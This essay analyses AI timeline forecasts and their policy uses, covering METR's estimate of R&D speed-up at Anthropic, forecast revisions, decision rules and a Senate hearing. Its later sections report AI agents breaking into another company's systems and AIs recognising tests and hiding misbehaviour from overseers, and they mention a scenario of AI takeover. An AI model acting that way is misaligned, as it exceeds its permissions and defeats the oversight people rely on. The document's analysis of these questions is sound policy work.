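METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about 15 interviews, scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and Anthropic's own forecasts. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

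The main measurement is a 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of Anthropic's internal index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. One possible explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. For example, if its index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year since, growth sped up 1.9-fold. If the earlier rate was really 13.6 points, the same recent progress is only a 1.4-fold speed-up. The other possible explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

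METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that anyone who looked only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same.

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its most capable internal model estimated their productivity at about 12 times its unaided level, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR gave these informal polls little weight because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

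Readers can check little of the evidence for METR's estimate that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up, because Anthropic removed more than half of what METR had found most informative. The cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and useful to competitors.

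Full publication might not have settled the question. METR says much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team disagreed about the conclusions. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. This uncertainty affects forecasts, because a date in 2027 depends on the speed-up continuing.

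METR was partly independent of Anthropic. It took no payment and criticised the company in public, although Anthropic let it use the company's models for free. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

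### From METR's estimate to a date in 2027

Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity would have a smaller effect, because progress also depends on computing power, which staff cannot increase by working faster. They also calculated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

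Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, which produced the fastest progress, the August version of the forecasters' own model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. In response, they kept the model's equations and ranges but used only the simulations that matched the new estimate, which would have been fewer than 400 out of 10,000. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because progress between May and November then had to be slower than in most of those simulations.

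Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from data if the model's structure is right. But a result that the model considered very unlikely is also evidence against the structure. Suppose a forecaster had been 80% confident in the model, which gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and had put the other 20% on some rival that gave it 30%. After the speed-up, confidence in the model should fall to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 35%

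The forecaster should then give the filtered date only about a third of the weight. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

The estimate of 1.7 may be wrong as well. If AI causes 80% of the speed-up, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies that AI alone makes progress between 1.24 and 2.6 times as fast. A result at the bottom of that range would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

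The forecasters also used simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the parameters. Anthropic's record of how much of its research is done by AI gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. None of these methods includes a further speedup from automation, so their dates may be too late. All three rely heavily on information from one company, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

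### Forecasters who moved less

Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly after reading the same report. He puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He thinks many of others' large revisions corrected an earlier mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their rapid internal progress for months.

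In May 2026, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell. He thought Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data then pointed to nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027.

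Another forecaster had said in advance how much such evidence would change his forecasts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, estimates that a fourfold gain in staff speed would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, almost exactly the figure that Lifland and colleagues later took from METR. The forecaster's best guess at the time was that the true gain in staff speed was only about 1.55-fold. If it proved to be fourfold, his median forecasts would fall from four years away to 1.3 for the automated coder, and from five years to 2.5 for a later milestone, "AI R&D parity".

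Those dates are about August 2027 and October 2028 if counted from April 2026, or early 2028 and spring 2029 if counted from October, when METR finished its work. By this standard, the AI Futures Project was right to move its dates a long way, but it may have moved them somewhat too far.

### Good updating or a loose model

The revisions can be read as a sign that the forecasters were doing their job. They published their reasons, moved their dates both earlier and later, and admitted when events had surprised them. Keeping every date unchanged during these 19 months would have meant ignoring a good deal of evidence.

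The direction of past revisions is a rough check on whether a forecaster uses evidence well. Forecasters who do should not be able to predict which way they will next revise the chance of an event by a given date, because if they could, they should have revised it already. Lifland's recorded median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then moved to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. Five revisions in the same direction suggest that he adjusted too little each time, though a run of real surprises could produce the same pattern. Since April 2025, he has moved his median both earlier and later.

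The other reading is that the models constrain their authors very little. In April 2025 the two versions of the AI 2027 timeline model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030. In January 2026 he put the automated coder about 1.5 years later than the new model did and AGI about 1.5 years earlier, which shortened the gap between the two milestones from roughly five and a half years to about two and a half. He had reasons for both changes, such as the model's omission of AI's effect on chip design, but together they removed more than half of the interval the model was built to estimate.

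When Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, he credited an argument that Lifland and a colleague had developed. He added that the argument probably persuaded him because "my intuitions have been shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown", a reference to weaker gains from simply training larger models.

Both readings fit parts of the record. The forecasters respond to evidence, but much of that response comes from their judgement rather than the model's equations. A date from the Project is therefore best read as the opinion of well-informed people who use a model to organise their thinking. The forecasters could show that the model contributes more by publishing, before the next round of data, how far each possible result would move their dates, as the Redwood post did.

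### Why the outcome will settle little

The arrival of the first superhuman AI researcher is a single event, so it can provide only limited evidence about which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that it happens by the end of 2027 and another gives 45%. If it does, the first forecaster's probability was only 1.33 times the second's, so an observer who began with no preference between them should be 57% confident that the first is the better forecaster. Weather forecasters can be compared over hundreds of days, which makes even a small difference in skill clear.

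The forecasts are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if one happens and what they predict arrives late, the delay would be little evidence of whether they were right. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and other companies supported him. After a partial slowdown, forecasters and their critics could disagree about whether the condition had been met, unless the forecasters say beforehand how long a delay would count as substantial.

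An evaluator also cannot simply set aside the cases in which someone paused development. In a hypothetical set of 100 futures, 50 would produce a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 if nobody intervened. Warning signs are clearer in those 50, so governments pause development in 30 of them, but in only 5 of the others. That leaves 65 futures without a pause, and the AI arrives by the deadline in 20 of them, or 31%. A forecaster who had correctly given a 50% chance without intervention would therefore look too alarmist.

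Forecasts can themselves cause a pause. Lifland and colleagues published theirs partly to argue for one, and if they succeed, the event they predicted will not happen when they said it would. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when a forecast of many deaths persuades people to stay at home. A forecast can also help make itself come true, for instance if investors who expect powerful AI soon pay for more computers. McCandlish withheld evidence out of a similar concern, fearing that an explanation of Anthropic's speed-up would help other companies speed up too.

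### Scoring forecasts with the actual inputs

Some parts of these forecasts can be tested sooner. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past measurements and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the researchers attributed to reasoning models, AIs trained to work through a problem before answering. This kind of test can show which curve best predicts the next few months, but not whether that curve would still hold if research were automated.

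Evaluators might also rerun an old AI forecast with the computing power companies actually used, much as climate scientists re-scored old projections with actual forcing. Suppose a model expected training compute to double twice in a year and an index of AI capability to rise by 16 points, but compute doubled only one and a half times and the index rose by 12. The forecast rise was a third too high, but the index rose by 8 points per doubling, as the model expected. The error came from overestimating investment in compute, not from misjudging how capability responds to it.

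METR's report already allows a rough version of this check. The speed-up at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an unexpected boom in compute cannot explain why the August model failed to predict it. The error is more likely in how the model relates AI assistance to progress, or in METR's estimate.

A full re-scoring would be harder for AI forecasts than for climate forecasts. Global warming has only a small effect on how much carbon dioxide people emit, but better AI brings in revenue that companies spend on more computers. Actual computing power therefore partly reflects AI progress, which the model is supposed to predict. If AI improved faster than predicted and investors responded by buying more chips, an evaluator who entered the actual computing power would attribute the error to the forecast of chip purchases, when it began with the forecast of AI progress.

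The evaluator would also need to know how much computing power each company spends on training, on experiments and on running AIs for its own researchers. Companies rarely publish these figures. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

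## Policy uses that need only possibilities or comparisons

A government can use a forecast without believing the date it predicts. It may only need to know that very capable AI could arrive early, which measurement to fund, or which of two policies would do better across many possible futures. These purposes look easier than predicting the year the automated coder will arrive, for which the AI Futures Model is inadequate. But each still needs its own evidence that the model is adequate for it.

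### Showing that AI could arrive early

Suppose that in late 2026 a minister's adviser wants to know whether plans should allow for a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. She is not a modeller, and she has to advise before the outcome is known. She looks up the share of simulations in which such an AI arrives by the end of 2027, and treats arrival by then as possible unless that share is tiny.

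Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the AI 2027 timeline model for roughly this use when they told titotal that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a "serious possibility". In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they report that correcting the faults found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median under Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The correction was large enough to discredit the original date, but early arrival remained possible.

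However, a conclusion can survive correction because the model would produce it almost regardless of the facts, in which case its survival is not evidence that it is true. In the accelerating version of the model, starting horizons of 15 nanoseconds and 15 minutes led to nearly the same date. Katzav's standard for a real possibility requires at least roughly correct knowledge of the mechanisms involved, and nobody has shown that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Simulations that reach 2027 only because of this assumption therefore show only that early arrival is conceivable, which is not enough to justify spending public money on it.

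The trend alone supports a better case, because at METR's doubling time since 2024, a 16-hour horizon would grow to a work-year in 1.7 years without any acceleration. The adviser would still have to assume that success on METR's tests carries over to real research, which Naam gives good reason to doubt. The slow growth in his figures makes early arrival less likely but cannot rule it out, because the figures cover only a few months at one company.

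Other simple methods give early dates too. Lifland and colleagues argue that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must recently have sped up AI research more than the one before. Extending that pattern gives a superhuman AI researcher in December 2027 if staff report their own productivity accurately, or in July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. Tom Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain a takeoff, which is one of the main points in dispute.

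Early arrival is therefore a real possibility, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the trend and from METR's work at Anthropic. The larger model adds a consistency check by showing that plausible figures for computing power, staff and automation can together produce an early date. It is much less suitable for ruling out possibilities. The model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's November estimate implied, so an adviser who ignored anything below 5% would have ignored that speed-up.

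The most likely failure is that readers mistake a possibility for a prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive. A year later, Mowshowitz wrote that dismissing the chance of superintelligence in 2027 was clearly a mistake, but he worried that some people now treated its arrival that year as the baseline.

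In 1951 American intelligence analysts used the phrase "serious possibility" to describe the chance of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Lifland and Kokotajlo avoided some of this confusion by also giving a figure of roughly 25% to 40%.

### Choosing what to measure

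A research funder with money for only a few studies might use an AI model to find out which unknown matters most. The usual method is sensitivity analysis, which means varying one parameter at a time to see how far the forecast date moves.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did. It attributes a significant part of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The coding error that titotal found affected the same part of the older model, and fixing it alone moved the median by nine months. Both results are reasons to measure how much AI is speeding up research now.

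That measurement is difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time they spend on one task is a poor guide to how much AI helps them. METR was considering other methods, such as automated analysis of the agents' transcripts. When METR staff later estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic, Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, so the unknown that had separated the two models mattered a great deal. This tests the models directly for this purpose, but it is only one case, and the same forecasters built the models and revised the dates.

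Sensitivity analysis can still mislead a funder, because varying one parameter at a time hides how parameters interact. In the coding-uplift formula, with Kokotajlo's endpoint of 20, shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 brings the automated coder forward by about 6 months if AI now makes programmers twice as fast, but by about 10 months if it makes them only 1.2 times as fast. An analyst who tried only the first case would underestimate how much the doubling time matters.

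A parameter can also look unimportant because the modeller varied it over too narrow a range or didn't vary it, as with the fixed 10% acceleration in the AI 2027 model.

The most serious risk is that the model omits an important unknown. No sensitivity analysis of the AI Futures Model would identify a shortage of training data as something to study, because the model does not represent one separately. A funder should therefore ask people outside the modelling team what the model omits before deciding what to study.

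With those precautions, current models are adequate for this use. A wrong answer may waste money on a study, but the study's results will often reveal the mistake. Unlike private funders, governments could also require companies to give a regulator the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

### Robust decision making

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set out a way to choose policies when nobody can agree on the odds. It became known as robust decision making. Analysts usually begin by asking what is likely to happen and then look for the best response. Lempert and his co-authors begin with the possible responses and ask in which futures each would fail. In later versions, the method has five steps:

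1. Officials and analysts agree on the goals, the available policies, the uncertain factors, and a model that connects them.
2. The analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors. They do not yet assign probabilities.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which a policy does badly, often with an algorithm that looks for what the failures have in common.
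4. They change the policy to remove the weakness, or add a warning sign that would trigger a change of course, and run the model again.
5. They show officials the remaining trade-offs, and the officials choose.

RAND applied the method to a southern California water agency's long-term plan. The plan did worst when the climate became much drier, imported water became scarcer than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground, all at the same time. The agency could watch for those conditions without first deciding how likely they were.

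An invented case shows how this might work for AI. A government wants inspection technology that would let countries check whether others are obeying an AI treaty. It can spend $6 billion to have the technology in 18 months, or $2 billion to have it in three years. It can also wait two years and then start the three-year programme, which will cost only $1 billion by then. Officials value the damage at $20 billion if a superhuman AI researcher arrives before the technology is ready.

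The table gives each policy's "regret", which is how many billions of dollars worse it does than the best policy for that future. If the AI arrives in two years, a government that waited has spent nothing on the programme but suffers the damage.

| Policy | AI arrives in 2 years | AI arrives in 4 years | AI arrives in 8 years | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Normal programme | 16 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
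| Wait | 14 | 19 | 0 | 19 |

Rushing is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but its worst regret is smaller than that of any other policy. The normal programme goes badly wrong only if the AI arrives within three years, so officials might look for a cheap way to speed it up if warning signs appear.

Officials can make this choice without agreeing on a date. Rushing costs $4 billion more than the normal programme and prevents $20 billion of damage if the AI arrives in two years, so on average it is worth the extra money if the chance of that is above 20%. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether a superhuman AI researcher is more likely than not to arrive in 2027, but both put the chance well above 20%, so they could agree to rush.

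The result still depends on judgements that no AI forecast can supply. The normal programme would have the smallest worst regret if officials valued the damage at $5 billion, or if the analysts left out the two-year future. A rule based on the worst case gives a far-fetched future as much weight as a likely one, so whoever chooses the futures has considerable influence over the result.

### Testing a plan by writing a story

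The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) proposes a test for policy recommendations that needs no numerical model. The person recommending a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each point what happens next and whether anyone in the story is ignoring their own interests for no reason.

The Project reports that the test exposed a fault in its own work. In a draft scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. The writers noticed that such an agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist. They revised the story to include an earlier crash programme to develop it, and also changed their current policy priorities.

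Other proposals might fail in different ways. Retraining displaced workers has a precedent in earlier waves of automation, but a writer who describes the workers' new jobs must explain why AI cannot do those jobs too. Someone who wants their country to win a race to AGI has to say what it would do with its lead. A law that makes companies liable for harm may prevent some careless product releases, but it may do little in a story where a company loses control of an AI it uses only internally. The Project accepts that such a law could still be worthwhile as part of a larger plan.

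A successful story proves little on its own. The Project compares it to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should require but which is not enough to win the contract. Detail also makes a story less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Lifland accepted this trade-off on AXRP, saying concrete hypotheses are valuable even when any particular one is unlikely. But people tend to overestimate the chance of events they can easily imagine, and the Project thinks anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the method's biggest risk. It recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points.

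Some organisations publish sets of scenarios for others to use. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five futures. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) also describes five, including some in which AI capabilities plateau. Officials can use such sets to look for a plan that fails in only one or two futures, which they could not do with a single scenario. GO-Science left out any UK government action so that officials could test their own policies against the scenarios. Officials must therefore work out for themselves what each policy would change.

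### Whether AI models can rank policies

Robust decision making requires a model that represents what each policy does. The Rhine delta team could change the dikes in its model and calculate how flood damage would differ. A user of the AI Futures Model can simulate a limit on computing power by slowing its growth and see how much later each milestone arrives.

Even this comparison can depend on a number nobody knows. Suppose a government could halve either the computing power that a company uses for experiments or the computing power that runs its AI researchers. If research effort is

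labour^s × experiment compute^(1 − s)

then the answer depends on s, the weight of labour. With s at 0.3, halving the compute for experiments reduces effort by 38%, while halving the number of AI researchers reduces it by 19%. With s at 0.7, the two figures change places. Kwa's guess, a value below one half, favours the limit on experiments.

What the AI Futures Model omits matters more than the uncertainty in its numbers. It produces only dates, but a government choosing between a pause and a licensing law would also need to know whether rival countries would comply, how many companies would evade the rules, and whether researchers would use any extra time to make AI safer. Lifland and colleagues base their own call for a pause largely on such matters, arguing that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe and that China could probably steal the method for training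 one. Those claims may be right, but they do not come from the model's equations.

Current models of AI progress are therefore inadequate for ranking policies. They can be used to compare how much two measures would delay AI research if the order stays the same across the whole plausible range of parameters. For broader comparisons, officials would have to build a larger model that includes the speed of AI research as one component, or rely on scenarios and expert judgement.

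### Whether a flawed model is better than none

Besides criticizing the AI 2027 model on technical grounds, titotal objected to how people used it. As a physicist, he expects a model to have a strong theoretical justification or a good record against existing data before anyone bases decisions on it, and he thought this one had neither. He was fine with people building rough models as an exercise, but he objected that the forecasters had attached this one to a gripping story and promoted it widely, and that some readers were making major life decisions because of it. He declined to offer his own forecast and advised people to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI.

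The forecasters replied that people have to make such decisions anyway. Law school, for example, is expensive now and its benefits last a whole career, so anyone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go is assuming that it will not matter for a long time. They argued that the alternative to a model is "vibes", and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They compared their work to military exercises that simulate an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though nobody expects the exercises to predict the war.

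They also found titotal's advice hard to apply. Extreme uncertainty could mean that AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives it a 0.3% chance of arriving during a three-year law degree. It could also mean giving some weight to AI company staff who expect AGI within a few years, which would make the chance far higher. There may be no plan that suits both cases. Someone who expects AGI in three years might take a government job immediately, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend several years studying first.

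Publishing a model also lets other people correct it, as titotal and Johnson did. But the corrections to the AI 2027 model came after its results had reached a large audience. Anyone who would act only if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was above 40% would have acted on the original 55% and regretted it when the figure fell to 30%. Someone who needed only to know whether the chance was above 5% would have made the same choice both times.

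The forecasters are right that refusing to forecast does not avoid the decision. But being better than no forecast is a low standard when simpler models are available, such as METR's trend with a wide margin of error or, since February 2026, Kwa's reduced version of the AI Futures Model. A flawed model can also be worse than none if it makes people more certain than the evidence warrants.

An expert can learn a good deal from a model with serious faults by changing the parameters and seeing which assumptions produce the forecast date, but a reader who sees only the date learns none of this. The first graph in the AI 2027 timeline forecast showed three sets of results, with medians of 2027, 2028 and 2032, which Lifland thought would help readers see how much the answer depended on the choice of parameters. He was reluctant to add a prominent warning that many parameters were guesses, because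 he feared that people unfamiliar with such forecasts would dismiss the model as useless.

Readers also could not assume that experts had checked the model. The scenario's many reviewers made it look authoritative, but one of the forecasters later wrote that almost none of them had looked at the timeline model, which had received perhaps 5% as much effort as the story.

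## Policy uses that need dates or probabilities

A government can prepare for AI to arrive early without believing any particular forecast, but some decisions need a date or a probability. A law has to state when it takes effect, and a finance ministry that must pay heavily for protection will want to know how likely the danger is. Governments can sometimes avoid needing either by writing a rule that takes effect when a measured quantity reaches a set level.

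### Putting a date in a law

Suppose that in September 2026 a legislator drafts safety rules for companies that automate AI research, to take effect on 1 January 2028. Kokotajlo's *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) gives about a 50% chance that companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. The chance that they do so by the end of 2027 must be lower, so on this forecast the rules would probably be in time. Six weeks later, Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo among them, thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, in which case the rules would probably be too late. A forecast whose median can move by a year in six weeks is inadequate for choosing the year a rule takes effect.

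The median forecast is the wrong date for timing rules, because rules timed to it come too late half the time, and being late may do far more harm than being early. A legislator who would accept only a 5% chance of being late needs the date by which the forecast probability reaches 5%. Forecasters are least reliable at this early end of the range, and METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic surprised the AI Futures Project.

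A date for reviewing a law is easier to justify. If the rules start as soon as companies can comply, and legislators must vote on them again after three years, a forecast that is wrong by two years does little harm beyond a badly timed debate, so current forecasts are adequate for setting the review date. Legislators also need to start early, whatever the forecast. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* points out that an AI bill needs 60 votes in the US Senate to overcome a filibuster, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

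### When a probability is enough

Suppose that a measure costs C and prevents a loss L if AI arrives early, and that p is the probability of early arrival. Without the measure, the government loses p × L on average. With it, the government pays C for certain. The measure is therefore worth its cost, on average, when

p > C / L

If the loss is $100 billion, a measure that costs $2 billion has a probability threshold of 2%, and one that costs $30 billion has a threshold of 30%. One forecaster puts the probability of early arrival at 10% and another at 60%.

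| Measure | Threshold | Average result if p is 10% | Average result if p is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $2 billion | 2% | Gain of $8 billion | Gain of $58 billion |
| Costs $30 billion | 30% | Loss of $20 billion | Gain of $30 billion |

Both forecasters should support the cheap measure but disagree about the expensive one. Their forecasts are therefore adequate for deciding on the cheap measure but not the expensive one, although nobody knows whether either is accurate. For the cheap measure, officials need only be confident that the probability is above 2%.

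Weil recommended judging models by asking what better information would be worth to the person making the decision. A study that revealed which forecaster was right would be worth nothing to officials considering the cheap measure, because they would adopt it either way. If officials considering the expensive measure thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right, they would put the probability at 35% and adopt it, for an average gain of $5 billion. If they had the study's answer first, they would gain $30 billion if one forecaster was right and nothing if the other was, or $15 billion on average. The study would therefore be worth up to $10 billion to them, provided it took no time.

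In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reported that team members' median dates for the automated coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. Partly because their forecasts differed, some thought it would clearly be good to start slowing AI development aggressively at once, while others thought it would be neutral or only weakly good. All agreed that the government should immediately try out a moderate slowdown to learn how to manage a bigger one.

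### What the calculation assumes

The rule compares averages, so it suits a government that could absorb the loss. A government that could not recover from the loss might reasonably act at a lower probability. The rule also assumes that the government pays the full cost whether or not AI arrives early, that the measure has no other benefits, and that officials can value costs and losses on the same scale. The forecasters must also mean the same thing by "early".

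If the measure prevents only a share e of the loss, the threshold rises to C / (e × L). A cheap measure that prevents a quarter of the loss has a threshold of 8%, and the two forecasters still agree. If it prevents only a tenth, the threshold is 20% and they disagree. In an illustrative example from the AI Futures Project, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and regulation lowers this to about 40%, preventing just under half of the expected harm. An equally effective but expensive measure would have a threshold of about 64% instead of 30%, so even the forecaster at 60% should oppose it.

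The forecasters may also share a mistake. For example, both might put the probability too high because they assume that success on METR's tests carries over to real research. The cheap measure would still be worthwhile unless the lower forecast was at least five times too high. Both forecasts could also be too low. Forecasters who gave 5% and 20% would agree to reject the expensive measure, and both would be wrong if the probability was really 50%. Panels have underestimated AI progress before, so officials should not treat agreement on a low figure as safe.

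People also disagree about the cost, C. For an American slowdown, C includes any advantage it gives China. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning that if Congress rushed into emergency regulation, "we will lose the race to China". The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely. It concludes that limits on computing power would use up some of the American lead but probably not all of it. Johnson and Kokotajlo could therefore agree on when AI will arrive and still disagree about slowing it down.

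A large enough loss makes the forecast almost irrelevant to the decision. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal to stop training new frontier models for perhaps ten years by making only chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. For someone who counts human extinction as L, C / L is close to zero even for a measure this drastic. But that person must also count every way the measure itself could lead to catastrophe, such as a conflict over enforcing it, and no timeline model estimates those risks.

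### Whether to wait for better evidence

By titotal's standard, which requires strong theory or a good record, current AI forecasts should not influence a decision about an expensive measure. Fist, Khan and colleagues take a milder view in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They see evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but are not certain that slowing it down would do more good than harm. They recommend measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. The probability needed to justify such measures is so low that the choice of forecast hardly matters.

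Those who favour acting sooner say that delay is also risky. In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Senator Amy Klobuchar, who was preparing a bill on catastrophic risks, says "we need to act now and not wait". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that reacting to events will not be enough, because they may move too quickly and a government needs to know what it is aiming for. The AI Futures Project adds that by the time everyone agrees that an automated coder exists, companies may already have built something more dangerous.

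In the earlier example, whether the government should wait for the study depends on how likely the loss is before the study ends. Suppose the study takes a year, and the forecaster who gives a 60% chance of the loss overall gives a 20% chance of it happening within that year. If this forecaster is right, a government that waits has a 20% chance of losing $100 billion and an 80% chance of paying $30 billion for the measure afterwards, for an average cost of $44 billion. If the other forecaster is right, the government never buys the measure and loses $10 billion on average. If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, waiting costs $27 billion on average, slightly less than the $30 billion for acting at once. But if the first forecaster's figure for the year is 30% instead of 20%, waiting costs $30.5 billion on average, and acting at once is better.

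The expected harm from waiting therefore depends on the chance that AI arrives soon, which is in dispute. Critics who reject the expensive measure are also making a judgment about that chance, since on these assumptions rejecting it makes sense only if the probability is below 30%. Current forecasts are adequate for measures with thresholds well below the range over which informed people disagree. When a threshold falls within that range, the forecasts are inadequate, and officials must decide on other grounds or look for a cheaper version of the measure.

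### What Kokotajlo told the Senate

Kokotajlo testified on 30 September 2026 at *Rogue AI* (2026), a subcommittee hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs. Two months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code.

In his five-minute talk, he gave a 50% chance of automated research by the end of 2028. He also described a trend, saying he expected AI misbehaviour to become harder for people to notice. AIs increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, and they are getting better at hacking, which could help them hide the evidence.

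The first of Kokotajlo's two recommendations was that AI companies be much more open. He complained that OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on the premises. This recommendation would hold even if automated research were 15 years away, because agents had already broken into another company's systems and outsiders needed to find out why. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports two other proposals from the hearing that would also hold in that case. METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting of incidents, and Senator Josh Hawley wanted companies to pay for harm their products cause.

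The value of the other recommendation depends heavily on when research will be automated. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. Suppose a company's total computing power doubles every year. Under the cap, its research computing would take about 2.3 years (log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3) to return to today's level, and would remain about 2.3 years behind where it would otherwise have been. If automated research is close, that delay could be very valuable. If it is 15 years away, the government could impose the cap a decade later, gain a similar delay, and avoid ten years of slower progress.

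Kokotajlo mentioned some benefits that don't depend on the date, such as lower prices for customers and more computing power for safety research. These are probably too small to justify a compulsory cap on their own. To judge the cap by the threshold rule, senators would also have needed to know its cost and the share of the harm it would prevent, but he estimated neither in his talk.

### Rules that wait for a measurement

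A rule for AI could take effect when a measured quantity passes a threshold, just as a floodgate operator can close the gate when the water reaches a mark on the wall, without knowing which year the river will flood. The rule would apply sooner if progress speeds up and never apply if progress stalls. This method fails if the rule relies on the wrong measurement, if nobody has a good reason for the chosen threshold, or if the response takes too long to carry out.

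Suppose that the measured quantity doubles every D months and the government needs T months to respond. It must then act when the quantity reaches

2^(−T/D)

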